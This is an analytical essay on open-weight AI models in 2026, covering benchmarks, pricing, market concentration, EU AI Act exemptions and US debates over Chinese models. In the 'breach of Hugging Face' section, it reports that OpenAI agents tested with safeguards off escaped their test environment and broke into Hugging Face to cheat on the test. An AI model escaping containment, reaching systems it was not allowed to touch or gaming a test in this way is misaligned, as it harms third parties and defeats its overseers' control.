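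The gap looked much wider eight weeks later. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, which gives 60 per cent of its weighting to tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, a difference of 12 points, compared with three on the previous version. Moonshot hadn't yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models downloadable that day, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. They were 26 points behind the leader and also scored lower than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

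Private tests are harder to prepare for, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. But Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects its index covers, so not all of the increase comes from the tests being private. It added a test of scientific research tasks, on which K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent. When Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, K3.1 Pro beat every closed model.

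Points on an index are hard to interpret, so some researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, and found the first day a public closed model had reached that score. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

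Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. His figures do not show the lag narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates are somewhat larger. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Overall, open models appear to be about three to seven months behind, depending on the task, so Mozilla's claim that they had "caught up" seems too strong.

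The best open models also come from very few companies. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro raised the highest score for a downloadable model on the new index from 32 to 46. If Moonshot had not released the weights, the gap between open and closed models would have stayed about twice as large at least until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open models by training directly on feedback from their users. The developer of an open model sees little of how it is used on other people's machines. Lambert expects open models to do best at repetitive automated tasks, where a business needs a cheap model that is good at one thing.

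### Prices, usage and revenue

Open models are usually cheaper, but the list price can mislead when a model produces many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The model produced 150 million tokens in the company's tests, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task.

On the newer index, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27. The tasks differ between versions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Kimi's, but they suggest that K3.1 Pro is far cheaper than the most expensive closed models and possibly more expensive than some others that perform better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the newer index, nine points more than Kimi.

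Prices can also rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla describes this as the first list-price increase for an open model, after almost four years in which the cost of matching GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold.

Usage is harder to measure because nobody can count what people run on their own machines. The best public figures come from OpenRouter. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month as the company receiving the most requests.

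In the week ending 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, up from 7.18 trillion in a week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese, up from one a year earlier, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent of the total. The three American models in the top nine processed about 9 per cent.

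According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, these numbers cover only traffic through its own service. They leave out people who go directly to OpenAI or Google and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, so they can't show shares of the whole market. Token counts also don't measure customers or money. Two of the ten leading entries in early September were free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Yicai's longer Chinese article, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing code, the largest share. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent. DeepSeek's most popular model received 5.2 per cent, though it processed nearly a third of all the tokens on the platform.

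Mozilla estimated in July that open models accounted for roughly a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue across the whole market. If both figures cover the same market, open models bring in about a twelfth as much revenue per unit of use as closed models. Customers benefit from the low prices, but developers of open models have much less income to pay for the next round of training, unless they have another business or a patient investor.

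Activity on Hugging Face favours well-funded companies too. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month, EleutherAI's Pythia 900,000 times and a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model 29,000 times. The models whose developers disclose the most were among the least downloaded. Downloads are a rough measure because automated software can fetch the same file repeatedly, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a 200-fold difference between Llama and OLMo 2. Hugging Face based its March 2026 review mainly on community activity on its site, which is a better guide to what developers experiment with than to what businesses pay for.

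### Who controls everything else

The headline of a June article by Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, presents open source developers as a "rebel alliance" that could break Big Tech's grip on AI. The best-known case against that hope is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, published in *Nature* in November 2024. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

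Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness, at its best, lets people examine a model, reuse it and build on it. But they argue that releasing a model's weights does not change who controls the computing power, data, labour and software frameworks that AI systems also need. A few companies own the data centres and can afford to collect data and pay large numbers of people to label it. Most developers also depend on NVIDIA's processors and its proprietary software for programming them.

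They also argue that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that it can strengthen large companies. Outsiders improve a free model at no cost to its developer, which can then use their work in its own products. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main frameworks for building models, came from Meta and Google, and each led other people to build AI in ways that suit its creator. A start-up that builds a product on an open model usually has to rent computing power from a big cloud company and reach customers through platforms it doesn't control. Companies can also use the good reputation of open source to argue against regulation.

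Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. The best American open-weight model comes from Amazon, which runs the world's largest cloud computing business and profits when people rent machines to run models. Compute costs top the list of obstacles in Mozilla's own survey. Google and Microsoft can offer their models to people who already use Google Search or Office. Tan and colleagues make this last point and add that closed laboratories often benefit from the evaluation methods, datasets and fine-tuning techniques that volunteers produce.

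The rise of Chinese developers is harder to fit into the argument. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't among the American giants that Widder, Whittaker and West mainly had in mind, yet they have taken a large share of traffic on OpenRouter and offer an alternative to the most expensive closed models. Cursor turned one of Moonshot's models into a commercial product that competes with the closed labs' products. Openness probably helped in both cases, because many Western companies would hesitate to send confidential code to a server in China but can run Chinese weights on their own machines.

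This shows that concentration can fall in one layer while staying high in another, since more companies now compete to supply models but a handful of firms still supply the chips. It doesn't refute the *Nature* article, whose claim is about openness on its own, because the Chinese companies also had investors and engineers and still needed scarce processors. Seven of eight popular open models come from one country, which isn't an ideal form of diversity because a single change in Chinese policy could affect all seven.

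*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) offers another reply, treating open weights as one part of a larger effort, alongside other layers such as the team, shared development and governance, product strategy and the design of the organisation. The paper largely accepts the critics' point and calls on governments to act on it. Mozilla's framework is of limited help here, because a description could record a model as fully open without mentioning that only three companies in a country can run it.

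### Publicly run inference

Tan and colleagues propose a more specific remedy they call public AI. They write that open source weights alone are "inert", because a model is useless to most people until somebody pays to run it and builds a product around it. They compare an open model to a free library so large that readers have to pay a private guide to find a book.

Tan and colleagues want governments, universities and non-profit organisations to provide the guide. Public money often goes towards training models but rarely towards inference, or running them. They want it to cover inference, fine-tuning and the collection of user feedback, and they want publicly accountable institutions to be in charge. A government could run the service itself, pay a private laboratory to do so or share the job with universities. It could also require private companies to make commitments on openness and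 safety.

The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States already runs open-weight models for researchers and lets them examine and change the models' internal calculations remotely. This helps auditors as much as builders, because a university group can study a model that needs eighteen data-centre processors even if it could never afford them. Sweden supported GPT-SW3, a model for Nordic languages, partly because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish.

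One objection to a public service is that dozens of companies already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that companies can withdraw access or change their terms. That concern is weaker for a model under a permissive licence than for one like Kimi K3, which large hosts can't offer without Moonshot's agreement.

Others would rather regulate private companies than build public services. Tan and colleagues reply that rules can prevent harm but can't guarantee that a teacher in a poor district has a good model to use. The two policies are compatible, though they compete for money and political attention.

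Public inference could also subsidise the companies it is meant to counterbalance. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other corporate developers would benefit if the state paid to run their models, because cheaper inference makes the products built on those models more valuable. A government could reduce this problem by favouring models such as OLMo or the Swiss national model, but its users might then get a weaker service than they could buy elsewhere.

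The most practical objection is that governments often run technology projects badly. Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the physics laboratory CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium as public or non-profit successes. GPS is the most encouraging example because it serves billions of people reliably. But its satellites last for many years and serve any number of receivers at no extra cost, whereas an inference service needs more processors as it gains users and must replace them as better ones appear. Tan and colleagues don't estimate what a national service would cost. A service for researchers seems a much safer place to start, because it would have far fewer users and could ration its time, as observatories do.

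## How European and American policy treats open AI

The European Union has written an exemption for open models into law, so it has had to decide which models qualify. The United States has no equivalent. American officials spent the summer of 2026 arguing about open-weight models from China and have published very little of what they decided.

### What the AI Act spares open developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that largely overlaps with foundation models. The provider is usually the developer. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which in practice means it is among the most powerful.

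| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

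The best argument for exempting open developers from the documentation requirements is that they have often already published much of the same information. But weights reveal little about the training data, which the Act's drafters gave as a reason for keeping the duties on copyright and data. Providers need a policy for finding and respecting publishers' notices forbidding data mining. They must also fill in a Commission template about the main sources of their training data, such as large public datasets and the websites they copied most. This summary is much less demanding than the OSAID's data information, because nobody could use it to build a similar system.

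The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a processor's basic calculations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Some of the resulting duties fit open-weight models poorly, since a developer can't protect weights from theft after publishing them. The developer can't withdraw the copies either, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

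A separate exemption covers AI systems (finished products) released under free and open-source licences. It doesn't extend to high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, to practices the Act bans, or to products with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open model must therefore still follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

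These distinctions now have financial consequences. O'Brien noted in the Open Source Initiative's August newsletter that the Commission would start enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a model counts as free and open-source

Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, quotes the legal test in *Europe and Open Source AI*, a July 2026 paper from the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage.

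Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails this test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, adds conditions once a product passes a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. The developer can still ask for credit and require the same terms for copies. The Commission also accepts narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

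The provider may not charge for the model, and the Commission counts indirect payment too. A model would lose the exemption if people could get it only by buying technical support or visiting a website that earns money from ads. But providers may sell optional services as long as anyone can use the full model without them. Moonshot's sales of API access, for example, wouldn't disqualify a model whose weights were free.

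The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. Still, the guidelines answer some questions that Basdevant and colleagues didn't, such as whether a licence with a limit on users is open enough.

The European test covers fewer parts of a system than the OSAID. It doesn't require a provider to release the training code or a detailed account of the data, so a model with weights under Apache 2.0 and decent documentation can be "free and open-source" in European law without meeting the OSAID. A company could use the legal term truthfully and still mislead customers who had the OSAID in mind. Baker wants the Commission's AI Office, or a similar body, to publish criteria for anyone claiming the exemptions, partly to prevent this kind of openwashing.

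The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, does not appear to have changed the test. Its main changes, a ban on "nudification" apps and later deadlines for high-risk systems, do not affect the exemption for open models.

### The test applied to Olmo, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Glimmer

Olmo passes, because the Allen Institute publishes the weights and far more besides on open terms. The institute would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, although the summary is easy to write when the dataset is public. Its smallest models may not owe even that. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate is

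operations = 6 × weights × training tokens.

The first 7-billion-weight OLMo, trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, comes out at roughly 10²³, almost exactly on the line.

Kimi K3.1 Pro does not qualify for the European exemption if Moonshot kept the conditions in K3's licence, which require large hosting companies to make a separate agreement. Even under a more generous licence, it would probably lose the exemption because of the amount of computation used to train it. The model uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by the same estimate its training would have passed 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion for K2, an older and much smaller model.

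Meta's Muse Glimmer had an acceptable licence in early September but no published weights, so it didn't yet qualify. If Meta publishes the weights with adequate documentation, the model should qualify even without training code or data, because it is small and unlikely to reach the threshold for systemic risk.

The guidelines also say that a company building on another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor says it used about three times as much computing power to train Composer as Moonshot used for the base model. If Composer counts as general-purpose, Cursor has the full set of duties for its part of the work, even though Moonshot's weights are open.

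### Openness as a condition of public money

The EU is also a customer and a funder. In June 2026 the Commission announced an Open Source Strategy that encourages public administrations to use open source technology. *Europe and Open Source AI* is Baker's advice on carrying out the strategy.

Baker proposes that the EU require AI model projects to meet the OSAID to get public funding. Projects that go further would receive more money and more time on public supercomputers. Officials would measure how much further they go using the MOF's classes and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's AI standard, which requires all of a system's data to be available and adds conditions on responsible use. Baker also wants a fixed share of public computing capacity reserved for open projects, and wants governments to score openness explicitly when they buy software.

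Baker accepts that the definition is controversial but argues that people will agree on a better one only after building and deploying real systems, and that Europe shouldn't wait for that. This is sensible because a funding rule is much easier to revise than a law.

The proposal would be hard to administer. The Open Source Initiative doesn't review individual AI systems, so the EU would have to appoint its own assessors and decide how detailed a description of the data must be. The higher tiers would also favour some projects for reasons unrelated to effort. A hospital that shared everything except its patients' scans could meet the minimum requirement but would never earn the extra support, while the developer of a model trained on public web pages could. Officials could avoid this by asking whether a developer had released everything it lawfully could, but neither the MOF nor the Alliance's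 standard uses that test.

Baker doesn't think a good licence is enough. If a government adopts an open model that wasn't developed collaboratively, she advises it to prepare an exit plan, because it would have the right to continue developing the model alone but little of the experience needed to do so. This applies especially to Chinese models, which Europeans can run on their own machines without learning how the developers made their decisions.

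### The breach of Hugging Face

Baker bases part of her case for European independence on American policy. She writes that in June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, and that OpenAI held back a release. The controls ended within weeks. In July, attention in Washington shifted to models that nobody can switch off.

That month Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with their safeguards turned off, and that the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

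Hugging Face's engineers first tried to use closed models to work out what the agents had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' guardrails blocked the evidence because it contained large amounts of real attack code. The engineers then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Uren quotes their account of how they used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the agents had touched. The work took hours instead of days, and the company didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

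This gave supporters of open models an excellent example, though it is narrower than it first appears. A closed provider could solve the problem of refusals by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, but those teams would still have to send confidential evidence outside the company.

Critics of open models could cite the same incident. Closed models carried out the attack, but OpenAI's test showed what capable models can do without safeguards. Uren expects open-weight models to reach that level soon, and people can quickly remove their safeguards. He still opposes an outright American ban on foreign open models, because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for defence.

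### The letter of 24 July

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the model's performance alarmed American laboratories, which were already angry about how Chinese companies train their models. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that the laboratories regard these models as "essentially stolen goods" because they believe Chinese developers trained them by distillation, using the output of American models.

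On 24 July, 35 companies published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models too soon. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla, which explained its decision in Tech Policy Press. The companies warned that restrictions could weaken competition and drive more people to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

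That warning makes most sense for restrictions on all open models, since restricting American ones would leave China as the main supplier. It applies less clearly to a rule against Chinese models alone, the option officials were mainly discussing. The signatories may have feared that such a rule would later be extended to other open models, or that American start-ups would lose cheap models before American developers had replaced them.

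Many of the backers also had money at stake. As The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many backers wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells processors to people who run any kind of model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later.

Anthropic was the best-known company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that he had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted protection from competition.

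### Who wanted restrictions, and why

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, several departments had drawn up measures to restrict Chinese models in 2025, but officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked them all. One of those officials, Sriram Krishnan, had since left the White House, and people concerned with national security had gained influence by the time K3 gave them a reason to try again.

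The table combines Axios's account with a *New York Times* report summarised by The Decoder and later reporting.

| Measure | What it would do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Require a licence to export American goods and technology to the listed company | Blocked in 2025; threatened in July 2026; not used by mid-October |
| Official warning | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | Blocked in 2025 |
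| Hosting order | Allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability | Blocked in 2025 |
| Sanctions | Restrict business with Chinese developers | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Cloud ban | Stop American cloud companies dealing with those developers | Discussed in July 2026, then shelved |
| Rules for federal agencies | Limit which models the government itself uses | Discussed in July 2026; some procurement bans reported by October |

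The two main reasons officials gave publicly for acting were theft and dependence. On 23 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". On 29 July Cotton (2026), the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. People inside the government also worried about hidden backdoors.

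The accusation of theft is disputed. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though the opposite claim might have benefited his employer. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but added that both countries use the technique widely, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the technique is that common, the denial is hard to believe. Distilling some of a model's abilities is also different from copying the whole model.

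Commercial motives are harder to establish. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. The source was involved in the political fight, and OpenAI's signature and Amodei's statement are evidence against the claim. But a laboratory could defend open weights in general and still lobby privately for measures aimed only at Chinese companies.

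### Whether Washington declined a ban

In September, Mozilla's Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The claim that it debated a ban is well supported. The *New York Times* spoke to more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures, and reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had discussed intervention with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

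According to the same account, the administration backed off a ban "for now" after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, so "declined" is too strong a word. The newspaper had also reported that officials preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. Officials told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that no ban by executive order was in the works, but this statement about current plans didn't commit the government to anything.

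Krikorian also leaves out that the proposed restrictions were aimed at China. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government defended open-weight models in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft. More accurately, Washington considered restricting Chinese open models and postponed the decision.

The government's treatment of DeepSeek fits this reading. Reuters reported in June (Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026) that a government committee had approved additions to the list, but that these had not been published. The list had not changed since October 2025, the longest gap between updates in over a decade, while Washington weighed the risks to trade with China. Trade talks may therefore explain the silence on Moonshot as much as the open letter does.

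### Testing American models

A separate dispute concerned safety tests. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models so officials can test their hacking abilities. White House officials briefed leading companies on the details on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models were exempt too.

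Trump's AI framework leaves out Chinese models mostly because it is voluntary and depends on developers' cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American officials can still download and test such models after release, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did when it tested K3's hacking abilities. They lose only the chance to test the models before release.

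Exempting American open models from testing is harder to justify on safety grounds, since their developers could cooperate with tests before release. The administration seems to have reconsidered. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported, citing WIRED, that officials planned to include open models once they reached the frontier. This may be a smaller change than it seemed, because Xinhua had already reported that an exempt model might face testing if its abilities improved sharply.

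Outsiders can't check which version the government adopted because the White House hadn't published the scheme as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### From September to December

On 15 September the Open Source Initiative and the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, called for more open American models. In a statement announced in the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), they ask for a national strategy with more investment and more cooperation between industry, universities and government. They argue that open models promote competition by lowering costs and giving users local control.

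The call was a better answer to worries about China than simply opposing restrictions, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models as long as those are the best available to download. But it had little official encouragement. In August the White House had published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that didn't include open-weight models, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

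*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government still hadn't put Chinese model developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou found narrower measures instead, including procurement bans and new technical defences at American companies. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that could expose its model's reasoning for others to copy.

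There is no sign of a general ban as of early December. Uren predicted in July that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was ending, partly because Beijing was considering export controls of its own. But major releases continued, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and Amazon's Ergo in December.

### What a part-by-part description would change

Some of the confusion in these disputes came from terminology. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters in July that the June order included "open-source scanning". Semafor reported this in an article about Chinese AI models, but he may have meant scanning ordinary software for flaws. In Tech Policy Press, Mozilla described the July letter as a warning about "open source software", although the letter concerned open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's September statement promotes Open Source AI and open-weight models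 together, so a government could answer the call for "more open models" with another model like Olmo or with weights alone.

A description would also show that the worries about Chinese models concern different parts of the system.

| Worry | Part concerned | What a description would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential data reaches China | The hosted service | A lot, because a company running the weights itself needn't send data to the developer |
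| Hidden backdoors | Weights and training data | A little, because it shows that the data is missing but not whether a backdoor exists |
| Copying by distillation | Training data | Something, if the developer documents its sources honestly |
| Misuse by hackers | Weights and safeguards | A little, because the danger depends mostly on the model's abilities |
| Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Licence and future releases | Something, because a permissive licence keeps the current version available |

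A developer distils another company's model during training, whether or not it later publishes its own model's weights. A ban on open weights would not stop a Chinese company from copying an American model and selling access to the copy through an API. Anthropic's changes to its own service rightly target distillation itself.

The effect of US sanctions on an open model would depend heavily on its licence. Large American companies need Moonshot's agreement to host K3, so a rule against dealing with Moonshot could end commercial hosting of K3 in the United States. A similar rule against dealing with Alibaba might hardly affect the smaller Qwen 3.8, because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone host it without contacting Alibaba. An official who knew only that both models were "open" could easily misjudge what a sanction would do. Khawam (2026) argues more generally in *How Export Controls Can—and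 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights work only at certain chokepoints.

Other disagreements would remain however well a model was described. Uren and a supporter of a ban could agree on how to describe every part of K3, including its licence and its removable safeguards, and still disagree about whether its value to defenders outweighs its value to attackers. The answer depends on the marginal risk and on how much risk a person will accept. Cotton would still be concerned about dependence on China even if Moonshot published all its data and code, because he objects to where the models come from.

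Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a rule that depends little on whether a model is open or closed. Every model, wherever it came from, would have to pass tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before its developer could enter the American market. This would be fairer than singling out one country, and it focuses on what a model can do. The rule would be easy to apply to cloud companies but very hard to enforce against people who download a model from abroad.

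The White House's testing scheme has a different problem with definitions. Xinhua cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials and companies may disagree about which models have "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. Mozilla's framework doesn't describe how capable a model is, so they can't use it to settle which models belong in the scheme.

### Uptake of the framework in policy

No law, government agency or technical standard appears to have adopted Mozilla's framework. Mozilla's August post mentions no adopters, although Surman presents the framework as a tool for regulators. The EU wrote its own list of what an open provider must publish, and agreed on the AI Act's text before the Columbia workshop.

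Baker, who led Mozilla for more than 25 years, wrote her paper for European officials who need to define openness. She recommends the OSAID, the MOF and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard, but doesn't mention Mozilla's own framework. She probably had a good reason, since a funding agency needs a threshold and the framework has none by design.

The framework may have had some indirect influence on policy. The Open Source Initiative, whose former director signed the 2024 text, worked with the G7 governments on a paper about openness in AI, and ideas from the convening could have reached officials that way. O'Brien's August newsletter mentions both the G7 paper and the new article by François and colleagues, but lists the article only as recommended reading. The framework's best-documented use is still Current AI's map of open source projects.
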